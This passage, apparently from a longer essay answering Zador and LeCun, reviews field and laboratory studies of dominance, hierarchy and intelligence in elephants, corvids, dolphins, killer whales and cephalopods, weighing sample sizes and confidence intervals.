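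Zador and LeCun were right that female Asian elephants lack a clear hierarchy, as far as observers can tell. But they chose the species that suits their argument and left out African elephants, whose females do have a hierarchy. "Tightly cooperative" also describes African elephant families better than the smaller, more changeable groups of Asian females.

The essay is roughly right about male elephants but exaggerates. Bulls compete for rank, and success brings them matings, but serious fights are rare because most bulls back down from a stronger opponent. Paternity tests at Amboseli show that older bulls father most calves, though younger ones father some.

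Bulls also provide the best evidence that testosterone influences dominance seeking. An adult bull periodically enters musth, which lasts weeks or months. His testosterone rises many times over, and he searches for females and becomes much more aggressive. Joyce Poole found at Amboseli that a bull in musth could dominate a larger bull that was not. This greater readiness to fight presumably comes with little change in intelligence.

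Water supply influences bulls as well as hormones. Caitlin O'Connell-Rodwell and colleagues watched males at a waterhole in Namibia's Etosha National Park and reported in 2011 that they formed a linear hierarchy in dry years, when many elephants depended on the same water. The hierarchy was less clear in wetter years, when the bulls could drink elsewhere.

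## Crows, ravens and jays

Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor about 300 million years ago, and birds lack the layered cortex that mammals have. Corvids, the family that includes crows, ravens, jays and magpies, therefore evolved their intelligence separately from apes and elephants. If the most intelligent corvids also had the strictest hierarchies, that would be independent evidence for a link between intelligence and dominance seeking, while the same finding in another ape species would add little.

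In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) gave eight hand-raised ravens an adapted version of the test battery that Herrmann and colleagues had used on apes. The ravens chose by pointing or pecking with their beaks, and the researchers repeated the tests every four months until the birds were 16 months old. The ravens were about as good as chimpanzees and orangutans at comparing quantities and reading a person's intentions, slightly worse at causal reasoning and communication, and clearly worse at keeping track of food that moved. On those spatial tasks, a chimpanzee's estimated odds of choosing correctly were about 4.5 times a raven's, and an orangutan's were about 2.5 times a raven's.

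With only eight birds, "about as good" is an imprecise result. On the causal tasks, for example, the data are consistent with anything from chimpanzees doing slightly worse than ravens to chimpanzees having 2.5 times the ravens' odds of success. The battery may also measure how comfortable an animal is with the experimenter. Pika and colleagues point out that four parrot species scored no better than chance on it, although parrots do very well on other tests. The two people who tested the ravens had raised them by hand, while the parrots worked with people they knew less well.

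Ravens also did well in the tube test that MacLean and colleagues used to compare species. In 2016, Can Kabadayi and colleagues reported that ravens did as well as chimpanzees, and that jackdaws and New Caledonian crows did almost as well. So it is reasonable to place ravens near the great apes, at least on the abilities these tests cover.

### Rank among ravens

Breeding ravens live in pairs that stay together for years and defend a territory. Ravens without a territory gather in loose flocks wherever there is a lot of food, such as at carcasses and rubbish dumps. In *Why are ravens smart?*, Bugnyar (2023) describes one of these flocks at a wildlife park in the Austrian Alps, where up to 100 ravens at a time steal food from the boars, bears and wolves. According to *Dominance in a socially dynamic setting*, about 70 per cent of the birds there are immature, 25 per cent are adults without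 a partner or territory, and 5 per cent are breeders.

Bugnyar's group studied about 100 marked ravens in each of two separate periods and both times found a clear, steep hierarchy, even though birds came and went all the time. Males tend to outrank females, older birds tend to outrank younger ones, and birds with a partner tend to outrank single birds because partners support each other in fights. A female starts to win more contests over food while she is still courting a male by preening him, and he benefits once he regularly preens her in return. Even so, about half of the birds go a whole year without a partner.

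The theory of contests predicts a hierarchy here, because a few birds can keep others away from a carcass or a feeding trough. When a raven wins a territory, it mostly leaves the flock and its hierarchy, though its intelligence presumably stays the same. The pair still chases intruders but no longer has to compete with dozens of rivals every day.

### Keeping track of rank

Ravens know a lot about each other's ranks. When a higher-ranked raven threatens a lower-ranked one, the lower-ranked bird often makes a distinctive submissive call. In 2014 Jorg Massen and colleagues played ravens recordings of these calls to simulate disputes between two birds they knew. In some recordings the lower-ranked bird gave way, as usual. In others the higher-ranked bird gave way, as if the two had swapped ranks. The study used 16 captive ravens, according to The Columbian, and they could see and hear a neighbouring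 group but not mix with it.

The ravens turned their heads and shook their bodies more when they heard a recording of a rank reversal, which suggests surprise or stress. PBS reported that they reacted more strongly when the birds in the recording were of their own sex. They also reacted to reversals in the neighbouring group, though less strongly. Live Science's *Ravens Have Social Abilities Previously Only Seen in Humans (Op-Ed)* adds that calls from another group did not upset them when the calls contained no reversal, so an unfamiliar sound was probably not the cause. Because the ravens had never fought their neighbours, they must have learned the neighbours' ranks by watching and listening.

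But an animal can keep track of rank without wanting a higher one. A low-ranking raven needs to know whom to avoid, perhaps more than the top bird does. Females reacted more strongly than males to the reversals, and Live Science suggests that this is because females rank lower and have more to lose from an upset. Ravens under attack also use what they know to protect themselves. *Attacked ravens flexibly adjust signalling behaviour according to audience composition* found that victims call more when their own relatives are nearby and less when the attacker's partner is.

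An experiment on pinyon jays, reported in 2004 by Guillermo Paz-y-Miño and colleagues, supports the same point about transitive inference. The researchers let each jay watch a stranger dominate a bird that the jay knew to be its own superior. When the jay then met the stranger, it acted more submissively than jays that had seen nothing to suggest the stranger outranked them. It had apparently inferred that it probably ranked below the stranger and used this to avoid a fight, as the animals in Doi and Nakamaru's simulation do. Chickens also avoid fighting a stranger after seeing it beat a bird that outranks them, so this use of inference is not limited to the cleverest birds.

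Corvids may not follow every kind of relationship equally well. *Testing relationship recognition in wild jackdaws (Corvus monedula)* describes an experiment in which females in their nest boxes heard calls suggesting their mate was copulating with another female. The females did not react. The recordings may have been unconvincing, or jackdaws may pay more attention to changes that affect who wins fights.

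### Breaking up other birds' partnerships

Ravens sometimes interfere when two other birds are preening each other or sitting close together. Massen and colleagues studied this behaviour among wild ravens in 2014. *Divide and Rule. Raven ‘politics’* (Massen and Bugnyar, 2015) gives the sample as 94 marked birds. Ravens that already had a partner mainly targeted pairs that were just starting to form, and tended to leave single birds and established pairs alone. Interfering was risky, because the pair fought back in about a quarter of cases, according to Discover Magazine's *Powerful Ravens Sabotage Others' Relationships*.

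The best evidence for a dominance drive in corvids is that ravens interrupt friendly contact between others. The interrupting raven risks a fight when there is no food to win, and it probably benefits by keeping two possible rivals from becoming allies and rising in rank. But a new pair would also compete for food and territories later, so a raven could gain from breaking it up without caring about rank for its own sake. When Discover Magazine reported the study, Massen was still collecting data on whether the interruptions prevent pairs from forming. Bugnyar notes that horses also interrupt friendly contact between others, and that researchers disagree about whether any of these animals do so strategically.

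Massen, Boucherie and Bugnyar (2025), in *Third-party interventions of common ravens, Corvus corax*, also recorded interference in fights. Ravens intervened in about 10 per cent of other ravens' friendly interactions and about 10 per cent of their hostile ones. When they joined a fight, they supported the aggressor more than half the time and the victim about a quarter of the time. They rarely intervened neutrally to stop a fight, unlike the primates in which Shultz and Dunbar recorded policing.

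High-ranking ravens may also advertise their position. Blum, Fitch and Bugnyar (2022), in *Social dynamics impact scolding behaviour in captive groups of common ravens*, taught 15 ravens to recognise a new "predator" and then showed it to them alone and in groups. In groups, the top-ranked birds scolded it for longer than the others did, but when alone they did not, so they were probably not just bolder or more afraid. *Effects of a short-term removal of the dominant male on vocalization* describes an experiment in which researchers removed the top-ranked bird from a group of young ravens for a month. The second-ranked bird then made more food calls. Both results could come from a desire for status, but discouraging challengers would also help a bird that only wanted to eat in peace. The spotty wrasse, a fish, also reacts when the top position becomes vacant, so the second result may not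 depend on a raven's intelligence.

### Jackdaws that lose by winning

Verhulst and Salomons (2004), in *Why fight?*, found that dominant males in one colony of jackdaws, which are small, sociable crows, consistently raised fewer fledglings, and that those fledglings were less likely to survive to the age of one. If high rank brings more food and better mates, high-ranking animals should usually leave more young, not fewer. *Social life histories*, a later 12-year study of free-living jackdaws, found that larger males reached higher ranks and that birds rose in rank as they aged, but that high-ranking birds had shorter lives.

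The hawk-dove game does not predict a lasting disadvantage like this. The colony may have been unusual. If it had plenty of nest sites, for example, dominant males would have suffered the harms of fighting without gaining the usual benefit. Or males whose prospects were already poor may have fought harder. An older review, *Ecological consequences of social dominance in birds*, reports that dominant birds survive better in several species, but it describes the evidence as surprisingly low in both quantity and quality.

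The jackdaw studies show that high rank can be bad for an animal, but they do not show why jackdaws seek it. A jackdaw cannot know how many young it will raise in its lifetime, so we cannot infer its motive from that number. Natural selection could have given jackdaws a drive for dominance because high rank usually helped their ancestors raise young, and they would then keep competing even where it makes them raise fewer. But a bird that fought only because it was hungry could also win often, wear itself out and raise fewer chicks.

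### Group life or problem-solving?

In *Cognitive Representation in Transitive Inference*, Bond, Wei and Kamil (2010) compared four corvid species with different ways of life. They scored each species from 1 to 3 on how social it is and on how much it depends on stored food.

| Species | Social life | Social score | Food-storing score | Birds tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinyon jay | Permanent flocks, often over 100 birds | 3 | 2 | 5 |
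| Azure-winged magpie | Groups of up to 20 relatives | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Clark's nutcracker | Solitary | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Western scrub jay | Pairs with their young | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The birds learned an order of seven colours, labelled here A to G. They saw only neighbouring colours together, such as B with C, and got food for pecking the higher one. After thousands of trials, Bond and colleagues tested them on new pairs such as C and F, and compared them with a computer model based only on how often each colour had recently been rewarded. The model chose C over F 38 per cent of the time, while the birds averaged 89 per cent, so they had probably learned something about the order itself.

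The species differed most clearly on the neighbouring pairs. Bond and colleagues scored each bird by how far it outperformed the model on them:

index = Σ(B − M) / Σ(1 − M)

B is the bird's accuracy on a pair, M is the model's accuracy, and the sums run over all six pairs. A bird that did no better than the model scores 0, and a perfect bird scores 1. The model averaged 56.5 per cent, so a bird that was right 80 per cent of the time on every pair would score 0.235/0.435, or 0.54. Birds that were more social tended to score higher, as did birds that depended more on stored food. Social life accounted for 23 per cent of the variation between individual birds, and food storing for 30 per cent.

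These percentages overstate the strength of the evidence. The statistical test treated the 21 birds as independent, but they came from only four species. Four species give three contrasts, which is very little evidence for separating two causes. The index also depends only on a bird's average accuracy, so a more attentive or hungrier bird would score higher even if it remembered the colours in the same way.

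The nutcrackers live alone, but they learned the order much better than the scrub jays did. They survive the winter on pine seeds that they have buried and must find again, and they have the most precise and lasting spatial memory of any corvid tested. This is what we would expect if the difficulty of finding food can favour intelligence even without rivalry inside a group. But Bond and colleagues call nutcrackers "resolutely and aggressively solitary", so they may use force to keep others away even though they have no group in which to hold rank.

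New Caledonian crows are also intelligent but have no obvious strict hierarchy. They make hooked tools from twigs and cut others from leaves, and experiments suggest that they can plan which tool they will need. Jennifer Holzhaider and colleagues reported in 2011 that the crows live mainly in small families, in which parents tolerate their young for a long time. But a family of four has little room for a hierarchy, and parents of many species tolerate their own young. The crows' family life is good evidence that skilled problem-solving doesn't require a large, competitive group, but weaker evidence that the crows have no wish to dominate.

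Family life does not always bring tolerance, either. Canada jays also live in pairs with their young, but the siblings start fighting when they are about six weeks old. After several days, one drives the others away and stays on the home territory, according to the University of Guelph's *Sibling Rivalry Pays Off for Canada Jays, U of G Research Finds* (2023). Competition for a single valuable territory seems to explain the fighting better than group size or intelligence does.

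Among these birds, hierarchies are more closely associated with group living and defendable food than with problem-solving. Ravens have steep hierarchies in feeding flocks, and large-billed crows without territories also form hierarchies when they flock. Nutcrackers and New Caledonian crows solve hard problems without living in such flocks. However, this pattern comes from a few well-known species, and nobody has measured hierarchies and intelligence in the same way across all of them.

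Of the about 130 species in the corvid family, only the common raven clearly has both a well-measured hierarchy in the wild and results from a broad set of cognitive tests. Including captive groups and species with only a handful of separate tests might add jackdaws, pinyon jays, carrion crows and large-billed crows. With five species, a correlation between intelligence and hierarchy steepness would have to be about 0.88 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so only an extremely strong link would be detectable.

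## Dolphins and whales

The ancestors of dolphins and primates separated roughly 90 million years ago, so dolphins also evolved their large brains independently. A 200-kilogram bottlenose dolphin has a brain of about 1.6 kilograms, nearly four times what Jerison's formula predicts and about twice the capuchin's ratio. Males in one Australian population form the most elaborate alliances known outside humans and use them to control females by force.

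### The alliances of Shark Bay

Researchers have studied the Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins of Shark Bay, in Western Australia, since 1982. The dolphins do not defend territories, and both sexes stay in the area of their birth, so a male that finds a fertile female usually has many rivals nearby. Connor, Krützen and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic intergroup alliances increase access to a contested resource*, describe three levels of cooperation among the males:

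| Alliance | Members | What they do together |
|---|---|---|
| First-order | Two or three males | Herd one female and keep her with them by aggression, for hours to weeks |
| Second-order | 4 to 14 males, mostly unrelated and of similar age | Steal females from rivals and defend their own |
| Third-order | Two or more groups from the second level | Help each other in fights over females |

Suppose three males from a second-order alliance of ten are herding a female when a rival alliance tries to take her. The other seven may come to help, but they are often scattered across the bay. A friendly alliance may be closer, and Connor and colleagues think this extra backup is the main benefit of the third level of alliance.

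Males choose their herding partners almost entirely from their own second-order alliance, which can last for decades. Some males always herd with the same partners, while others change partners within a season. Friendships between alliances are looser, and two alliances that share an ally are not always allied with each other. For example, one alliance of seven males was friendly with both an alliance of 14 and a separate trio, but those two were not friendly with each other.

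Connor and colleagues analysed records of 121 males from 2001 to 2006 to find out whether these relationships help males gain females. They measured the bond between two males by how often observers saw them together, leaving out times when the males were feeding or herding a female. The table uses the results to compare the best-connected male with a hypothetical male who had no such bonds. Brackets show 95 per cent confidence intervals.

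| Bonds with | Odds of herding a female on a given day | Longest time with one female |
|---|---|---|
| Males in his own second-order alliance | 2.1 times as high (1.5 to 3.0) | 2.8 times as long (2.0 to 3.9) |
| Males in other alliances | 1.3 times as high (0.7 to 2.2) | 1.9 times as long (1.2 to 3.1) |

Friends in other alliances therefore seem to help a male keep a female, but there is no clear evidence that they help him get one. Real males differed less than the table suggests, because a male with no bonds would not belong to an alliance. It is also possible that males who are good at keeping females attract more friends.

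Connor and colleagues found no significant effect of alliance size and emphasise that relationships matter more. I would give the null result less weight, because size differs only between alliances, and the 102 males in the main analysis belonged to only 12 second-order alliances.

### Control without a strict ranking

Male dolphins that herd females in alliances gain and keep control over mating by force, so they dominate the females they herd. Fights between alliances carry a high risk of injury. But a male can gain control over mating without outranking most other males if he has enough partners. A lone male would struggle to hold a female against a team and cannot force others to help him, so he and his partners have leverage over each other. Female bonobos also gain power over males through coalitions.

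The team may still have an internal ranking. Observers cannot tell how the two or three males herding a female share matings with her, so one male may get most of them. Males in the same second-order alliance also differ widely in how much time they spend with females.

Male chimpanzees use allies to rise in rank, which brings them more matings. *Inter-group alliance dynamics in Indo-Pacific bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops aduncus)* compares chimpanzees with these dolphins and finds that friendships between dolphin alliances also shift over time and depend on friendly contact. Choosing and keeping allies at three levels presumably takes considerable social intelligence. The dolphins use these alliances to compete, so cooperation among intelligent animals doesn't show that they lack an interest in control.

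However, intelligence does not seem to explain where these alliances occur. Nobody has shown that the dolphins without alliances are less intelligent. Connor, Cioffi and colleagues note in *Male alliance behaviour and mating access varies with habitat* (2017) that some bottlenose dolphin populations have no male alliances, while others have simple pairs or, in Shark Bay, nested alliances. Within Shark Bay, they found that alliance behaviour and access to females varied with habitat. Simon Allen, who worked on the 2022 study, said in the University of Western Australia's *Teams of rivals* that the bay's rich seagrass beds almost certainly have something to do with its unusual dolphin society. Comparing populations cannot isolate the effect of food or habitat, because they include more than one species and differ in other ways.

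### Rank in captivity

Dolphins kept in pools form dominance relationships. Samuels and Tara Gifford watched two males and five females at Brookfield Zoo, near Chicago, for about 681 hours over four and a half years. They scored contests much as the baboon researchers at Amboseli did, counting flinching and fleeing as signs of submission. Samuels included the study in *A Systematic Approach to Measuring the Social Behavior of Bottlenose Dolphins* (1996), and the pair published it as a paper in 1997.

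The males won 95.9 per cent of 831 decided contests with adult and maturing females. The younger male, Stormy, dominated females even before he outgrew them, so weight alone does not explain the result. Older females dominated younger ones, and their ranking stayed the same for more than a year at a time.

The two males had a much less stable relationship. The older one, Nemo, won 67 per cent of their contests in 1988, before he fell ill and was away from the group for almost two months. After he returned, Stormy won 79 per cent during the rest of 1989. In 1990 neither stayed dominant for more than about three months, and they fought nearly three times as often as in the other years. From 1991 Stormy won 88 per cent. He had gained about 20 kilograms during the study, so this may have been a young male overtaking an older one, but it could also be how allied males normally behave. It is impossible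 to tell which from one pair, and the 831 contests are much weaker evidence about male dolphins in general than the same number spread across many pairs would be.

Later research found that dolphins may attack the winner soon after losing a fight. In *Post-conflict affiliation as conflict management in captive bottlenose dolphins (Tursiops truncatus)*, Yamamoto, Morisaka and colleagues (2015) observed opponents for ten minutes after a fight. If neither opponent had friendly contact with any other dolphin, the loser attacked the winner in 50 per cent of cases on average, compared with 16 per cent in control periods. Winners attacked again in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent. Both were less likely to attack after friendly contact with each other or with a bystander. The losers' retaliation makes these dolphins more like Tonkean macaques than rhesus macaques, whose losers rarely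 retaliate.

Captivity affects competition because keepers choose the group and provide the food, and a dolphin that loses a fight cannot leave the group. Caldwell, Caldwell and Townsend (1968), in *Social Behavior as a Husbandry Factor in Captive Odontocete Cetaceans*, reported that lethal attacks accounted for a large share of deaths in collections with several animals, and blamed the lack of space for creating an abnormal social environment. Introductions also cause conflict. When a zoo put two unfamiliar females with two residents for 16 days, contests among the females occurred about once every 24 minutes, compared with about once every 167 minutes among females that knew each other.

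Samuels argues that captivity alone is unlikely to create dominance. The zoo dolphins used almost the same aggressive and submissive behaviour as wild dolphins in Shark Bay. The two males swam together and performed synchronised displays, as wild allies do. Contests between males and females peaked in the seasons when wild dolphins in Florida breed.

I find this convincing evidence that dolphins can form dominance relations, but not of how often wild dolphins do. De Silva and colleagues suggested that female Asian elephants avoid competition by leaving, and wild dolphins may do the same. Samuels predicted that individual males would dominate individual females, that allied males would have changeable ranks, and that females that meet regularly would have stable ones. Fieldwork could test these predictions.

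### What observers on a boat can miss

Testing those predictions is hard because most contests happen under water. For the alliance study, researchers in Shark Bay used only the first five minutes of each survey to record which dolphins were together. This method works well for measuring association but poorly for identifying which dolphins yield to others.

The zoo figures can be used to estimate roughly how hard it would be to rank wild females. If two wild females had contests as often as the familiar females at Brookfield, observers would need about 33 five-minute surveys of the two together to expect one contest, or about 330 if only one contest in ten were visible from the boat. A group of ten females has 45 pairs, and each pair would have to meet several times before observers could rank the females with confidence.

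A lack of recorded dominance among wild dolphins is therefore weak evidence that they have none. Even with baboons, which are far easier to watch, Samuels points out that early researchers concentrated on the males' conspicuous fights and thought that females had few consistent ranks. Systematic sampling later showed that female baboons have stable ranks based on kinship.

### Leaders and fighters among killer whales

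Old females have an unusual role among the fish-eating "resident" killer whales of the north-east Pacific. Sons and daughters both stay with their mother for life. *A long postreproductive life span is a shared trait* found that females can expect to live more than 20 years after they stop breeding. *Postreproductive female killer whales reduce socially inflicted injuries in their male offspring* (Grimes, Brent and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that these old females know when and where to find food, lead the group when it forages, and share 57 per cent of the fish they catch.

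This is good evidence of leadership. The others presumably follow an old female because she knows where the salmon are, which also gives her leverage. Observers would need to see her take fish from others or drive them away by force to conclude that she is dominant, and giving away more than half her catch suggests something other than dominance. Leading the group also does not give her control over reproduction. Grimes and colleagues report that when older and younger females compete to reproduce, the older ones do worse.

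Grimes and colleagues used tooth marks to study conflict among resident killer whales. These whales do not eat animals that could bite them back, and no other animal hunts them, so the parallel scars on their skin come from other killer whales. The researchers used 6,934 photographs of 103 whales to calculate the proportion of each whale's visible skin that had these marks. Males whose mothers had stopped breeding had 35 per cent fewer tooth marks than other males, according to the University of York. Having a mother that was still breeding made no clear difference, and old females did not seem to protect their daughters, their grandchildren or the rest of the group.

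It isn't clear how the mothers do this. They might back their sons in fights, as bonobo mothers do, or use their knowledge of other groups to help their sons avoid conflict. Old females have the fewest tooth marks of any age group, so they probably don't fight much themselves.

The scars are evidence that killer whales injure each other, but the winner of a fight can't be identified from them, and some come from rough play. Ramming can also cause serious injuries without leaving tooth marks. The whales therefore can't be ranked by their scars, and these data neither establish a dominance hierarchy nor rule one out.

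Observers occasionally see violence directly. *Infanticide in a mammal-eating killer whale population* describes a male that gripped a newborn calf's tail in his teeth and dragged it forward, apparently drowning it. The calf's mother rammed him. His own mother was also involved, and both he and she had fresh tooth scars afterwards. Infanticide can create mating opportunities for a male, because a female that loses her calf may breed again sooner, but one incident is weak evidence of how male killer whales normally compete.

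Sperm whales are less well understood. Females live with their young in long-lasting groups, and the adults may form a ring around the calves when killer whales attack. This is clear evidence of cooperation, but it doesn't show whether an old female leads the group or whether its members have ranks. Adult males mostly live apart from these groups and weigh about three times as much as females. In primates, a size difference like that usually goes with intense competition for mates, and male sperm whales sometimes fight. There is no good evidence for a strict hierarchy in either sex, but sperm whales are hard to observe because they spend much of their lives hundreds of metres below the surface.

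### Brain size across whales and dolphins

Sperm whales also show how much the choice of brain measure matters. Their brains are the largest of any animal, at about 8 kilograms, but a 40-tonne male's brain is only about 0.6 times the size Jerison's formula predicts for its body weight. *The social and cultural roots of whale and dolphin brains* (Fox, Muthukrishna and Shultz, 2017) compared brain size with social life across 46 species of whales, dolphins and porpoises, allowing for body size and shared ancestry.

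Species with mid-sized groups had the largest brains, followed by those that form very large groups, and mostly solitary species had the smallest. A species with mid-sized groups has a brain an estimated 35 per cent heavier than that of a mostly solitary species of the same body size, but the data are consistent with anything from 5 per cent lighter to 91 per cent heavier. Large-brained species also ate more types of prey, so this study is no better than the primate studies at separating the demands of social life from those of finding food.

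Fox and colleagues also gave each species a "social repertoire" score. They searched published reports for eight kinds of behaviour:

- alliances
- care of others, including other animals' young
- cooperation with other species
- group hunting
- group defence against predators
- social play
- social learning
- complex calls

Species with larger brains for their body size had higher scores, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of papers published on each species.

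None of these eight categories measures dominance. Alliances come closest, but a species scores for having them whether the allies share food or fight over a female. The herding of females in Shark Bay therefore raises the bottlenose dolphin's score for cooperative behaviour. Because a species with a high score could compete intensely or very little, the study cannot show whether large-brained whales and dolphins are more or less inclined to dominate.

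Another weakness is that some behaviours in the data rest on a single report. Fox and colleagues excluded species with no reported social behaviour and fewer than 50 papers, which is sensible, since nobody may have looked for it. But a little-studied species with one striking report of social behaviour could still be included, which may make poorly known species look more social than they are. Baleen whales, such as blue whales and humpbacks, tend to have smaller relative brain sizes and looser groups than dolphins, so part of the pattern may come from one ancient evolutionary split, as in Felsenstein's example.

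Robert Barton, one of Lindenfors's co-authors, cautioned in Scientific American against inferring causes from these correlations. He also argued that researchers should look at specific brain regions, which may evolve differently. This matters especially for dominance, because comparing whole brains could miss a link like the one he and Lindenfors found between male competition and the primate amygdala.

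## Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid

Octopuses, cuttlefish and squid are cephalopods, a group of molluscs related to snails and clams. The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived more than 500 million years ago, and cephalopods evolved complex behaviour separately from birds and mammals. *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* (Ponte, Taite and colleagues, 2021) reports that cephalopods have the largest and most complex nervous system of any invertebrate, and that their brains are bigger for their body weight than those of fish and reptiles.

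Most cephalopods live short lives and die after breeding once, and octopuses spend most of their time alone. If dominance seeking comes with intelligence, octopuses should show it even though they are solitary, but if it comes from social life, as LeCun argues, they should show little of it.

### How intelligent they are

In Schnell and colleagues' *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), cuttlefish could take one food at once or wait for a better one. Their maximum waits ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, comparable to those of some large-brained vertebrates. According to the University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub-standard snacks*, rats, chickens and pigeons find it much harder to leave food uneaten than apes, crows and parrots do. The cuttlefish that waited longer were also better at learning which of two signals earned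 food and then adjusting when the rule reversed. But only six cuttlefish took part, and with so few animals a correlation has to reach about 0.81 to be significant at the 5 per cent level.

Schnell suggested that this patience comes from camouflage. A cuttlefish gives away its position when it moves to feed, so it benefits from waiting for food worth the risk. If that is right, self-control can evolve without a strict hierarchy in which low-ranking animals must hold back around higher-ranking ones.

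Octopuses can solve problems, navigate and learn by watching others. Veined octopuses carry coconut shell halves and put them together as a shelter. However, nobody seems to have given cephalopods a broad set of tests like the one for apes and ravens. Neuron counts don't settle how intelligent they are compared with other animals either, because a common octopus has about 500 million neurons, but most of them are in its arms.

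### Brain size and group living

In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026) tested whether large-brained cephalopods are more social. They went through 3,933 papers and collected data on 79 species, about a tenth of living cephalopod species. Their predictions came from a mathematical model in which a larger brain uses more energy but stores more useful knowledge. If animals learn mainly by trial and error, the model predicts larger brains where knowledge gives access to more food. It also predicts that companions have little effect on brain size, because the animals don't learn much from them.

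The researchers registered their predictions in advance, which made it harder to adjust them to fit the results. They expected species in rich, complex habitats to have larger brains, and they expected a weak, absent or negative link between brain size and social life. The table shows how brain size differed between groups of species, after allowing for body length and shared ancestry.

| Comparison | Estimated difference | 95% interval |
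|---|---|---|
| Seafloor species compared with open-water species | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Gregarious species compared with all others | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| The same comparison among squid and cuttlefish only | −0.24 | −0.76 to 0.25 |

On a logarithmic scale, the brain volume of a seafloor species tends to be 0.58 standard deviations larger than that of an open-water species of the same length. A difference of one standard deviation in body length went with a difference of about 0.75 in brain volume, so the effect of habitat is fairly large if the estimate is accurate. Given the data and the model's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true difference between habitats lies between 0.08 and 1.07, so it is probably above zero but could be very small.

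The interval for sociality includes zero, so gregarious species could have clearly smaller brains than other species, similar ones, or slightly larger ones, but probably not much larger ones. The prediction about sociality was easy to satisfy, since only a clearly positive result would have contradicted it. The habitat prediction could more easily have failed, though it also follows from other ecological theories.

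Basava and colleagues do not claim that rich habitats caused brains to grow, because species with larger brains may instead have been better able to move into such habitats. They also had measurements from only one animal for most species. Still, the results are good evidence that large brains can evolve without stable groups full of rivals, however the dispute over primate brain size is settled.

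These results concern group living, not dominance. Basava and colleagues called a species gregarious if its members usually or always swim in schools. Squid that school may have no ranks, and an octopus that lives alone may still throw a neighbour out of a den. The study's main analysis included no measure of fights, evictions or rank, so it can't show whether large-brained cephalopods seek dominance more or less than others.

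### Fights over dens and mates

Octopuses have soft bodies and many predators, so they need shelter. *Den-Associated Behavior of Octopus rubescens Revealed by a Motion-Activated Camera Trap System* (Humbert, Williams and Onthank, 2022) cites evidence that common octopuses spend up to 88 per cent of daylight hours in a den, and that in some species a shortage of dens limits the population. One animal can guard a den, so contest theory predicts fights over it. In a 1976 laboratory study of ruby octopuses, 47 per cent of interactions ended with an octopus losing its den. Humbert and colleagues filmed ruby octopuses living in discarded bottles off Washington State and found that they often met one another in the wild too.

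Males also compete for females. *Breaking Boundaries* (2026), a paper on octopus mating, cites reports of male day octopuses restraining females, and of male squid using coercion or sneaking to fertilise more eggs. Male algae octopuses follow and guard females, and the guard is sometimes the biggest male in the area, according to Scientific American's *Mistaken Octopus Sex Identity Leads to Multi-Armed Wrestling Match*. A male that keeps rivals away by force or threat is dominant over them, even if only while he is guarding the female.

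Some male cuttlefish deceive their rivals. Culum Brown and colleagues reported in 2012 that a male mourning cuttlefish swimming between a female and a rival sometimes shows male courtship colours on the side facing her and female colours on the side facing him, so the rival has no reason to interrupt. Males did this 39 per cent of the time when exactly one female and one rival were present, and never in other groupings. This deception wins matings without a fight, as Pawlowski, Lowen and Dunbar suspected cunning does for low-ranking male primates.

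Cannibalism is also common. Basava and colleagues found reports of it for 21 of their 79 species, and little information about the rest. Eating another octopus isn't dominance, because it gives the eater no lasting control over others. But the risk of being eaten gives octopuses good reason to avoid each other, so their avoidance is weak evidence that they are peaceful.

### Crowded octopuses at Jervis Bay

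Gloomy octopuses, which usually live alone, gather at two sites in Jervis Bay, Australia, where food is plentiful but good shelter is mostly limited to a small area. The University of Sydney's *Octopuses shed their asocial reputation* (2016) describes 186 interactions at the first site, some of them vigorous fights. Darker octopuses behaved more aggressively, and paler ones tended to retreat. If a rival can judge from an octopus's colour how ready it is to fight, some disputes can end before either animal is hurt.

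The first site had formed around an object left by people, which might have caused the unusual behaviour. Scheel, Chancellor and colleagues then found 10 to 15 octopuses living around natural rock a few hundred metres away (*A second site occupied by Octopus tetricus at high densities*, 2017). These octopuses also evicted each other from dens and defended mates, and some tried to keep particular individuals out of the site.

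The second site had 13 occupied dens and 10 empty ones, according to the University of Illinois at Chicago's *New evidence suggests that octopuses aren’t loners*. An octopus that only wanted shelter could apparently have used an empty den instead of evicting a neighbour. Such evictions are the best hint in cephalopods of an interest in control beyond the need for shelter, but only a hint, because the empty dens may have been worse and a male could gain matings by removing a rival.

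Octopuses at the first site also throw shells, silt and algae. An octopus gathers the material in its arms and blasts it through the water with a jet from its siphon, the tube it uses for swimming. Godfrey-Smith, Scheel and colleagues (2022, *In the line of fire*) analysed 21 hours of video from 2015 in which about ten octopuses interacted 1,543 times, or 73 times an hour. They counted 102 throws, of which 17 hit another octopus. About a third of the throws happened while an octopus was cleaning its den, but just over half followed an interaction with another octopus.

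Some throws seem to be aimed. Octopuses usually throw from between their two front arms, but 14 throws came out at a different angle. Six of those hit another octopus, compared with 11 of 84 ordinary throws. Two females made two thirds of the throws, but the statistical test treated every throw as independent, so the difference could partly reflect those two animals' habits or positions.

Even aimed throws are weak evidence of dominance seeking. Females made 90 of the throws and males 11. In a separate recording from 2016, five of one female's ten throws hit a male in the next den who had repeatedly tried to mate with her. She may have been trying to keep him away rather than outrank him. Godfrey-Smith and colleagues never saw a target throw anything back or start a fight over a hit.

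One male at the site is a better candidate. He was the most active octopus in the 2015 video and interfered to varying degrees with others as they arrived and left. This could have helped him control access to females, much as a guarding male does, but the video isn't enough to tell what he gained.

### Octopuses that punch fish

Day octopuses often hunt with several species of reef fish. Sampaio, Sridhar and colleagues filmed 13 of these hunts in the Red Sea and reconstructed the animals' movements in three dimensions (*Multidimensional social influence drives leadership and composition-dependent success in octopus–fish hunting groups*, 2024). They counted how often one animal moved off and another followed, and how often an animal that moved off turned back because another stayed put.

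Goatfish did most of the exploring and so largely determined where the group might go. The octopus had the most influence over whether and when the group moved, because the fish tended to turn back if the octopus did not follow. This influence depends partly on the octopus's ability to reach into crevices and flush out prey that the fish cannot reach.

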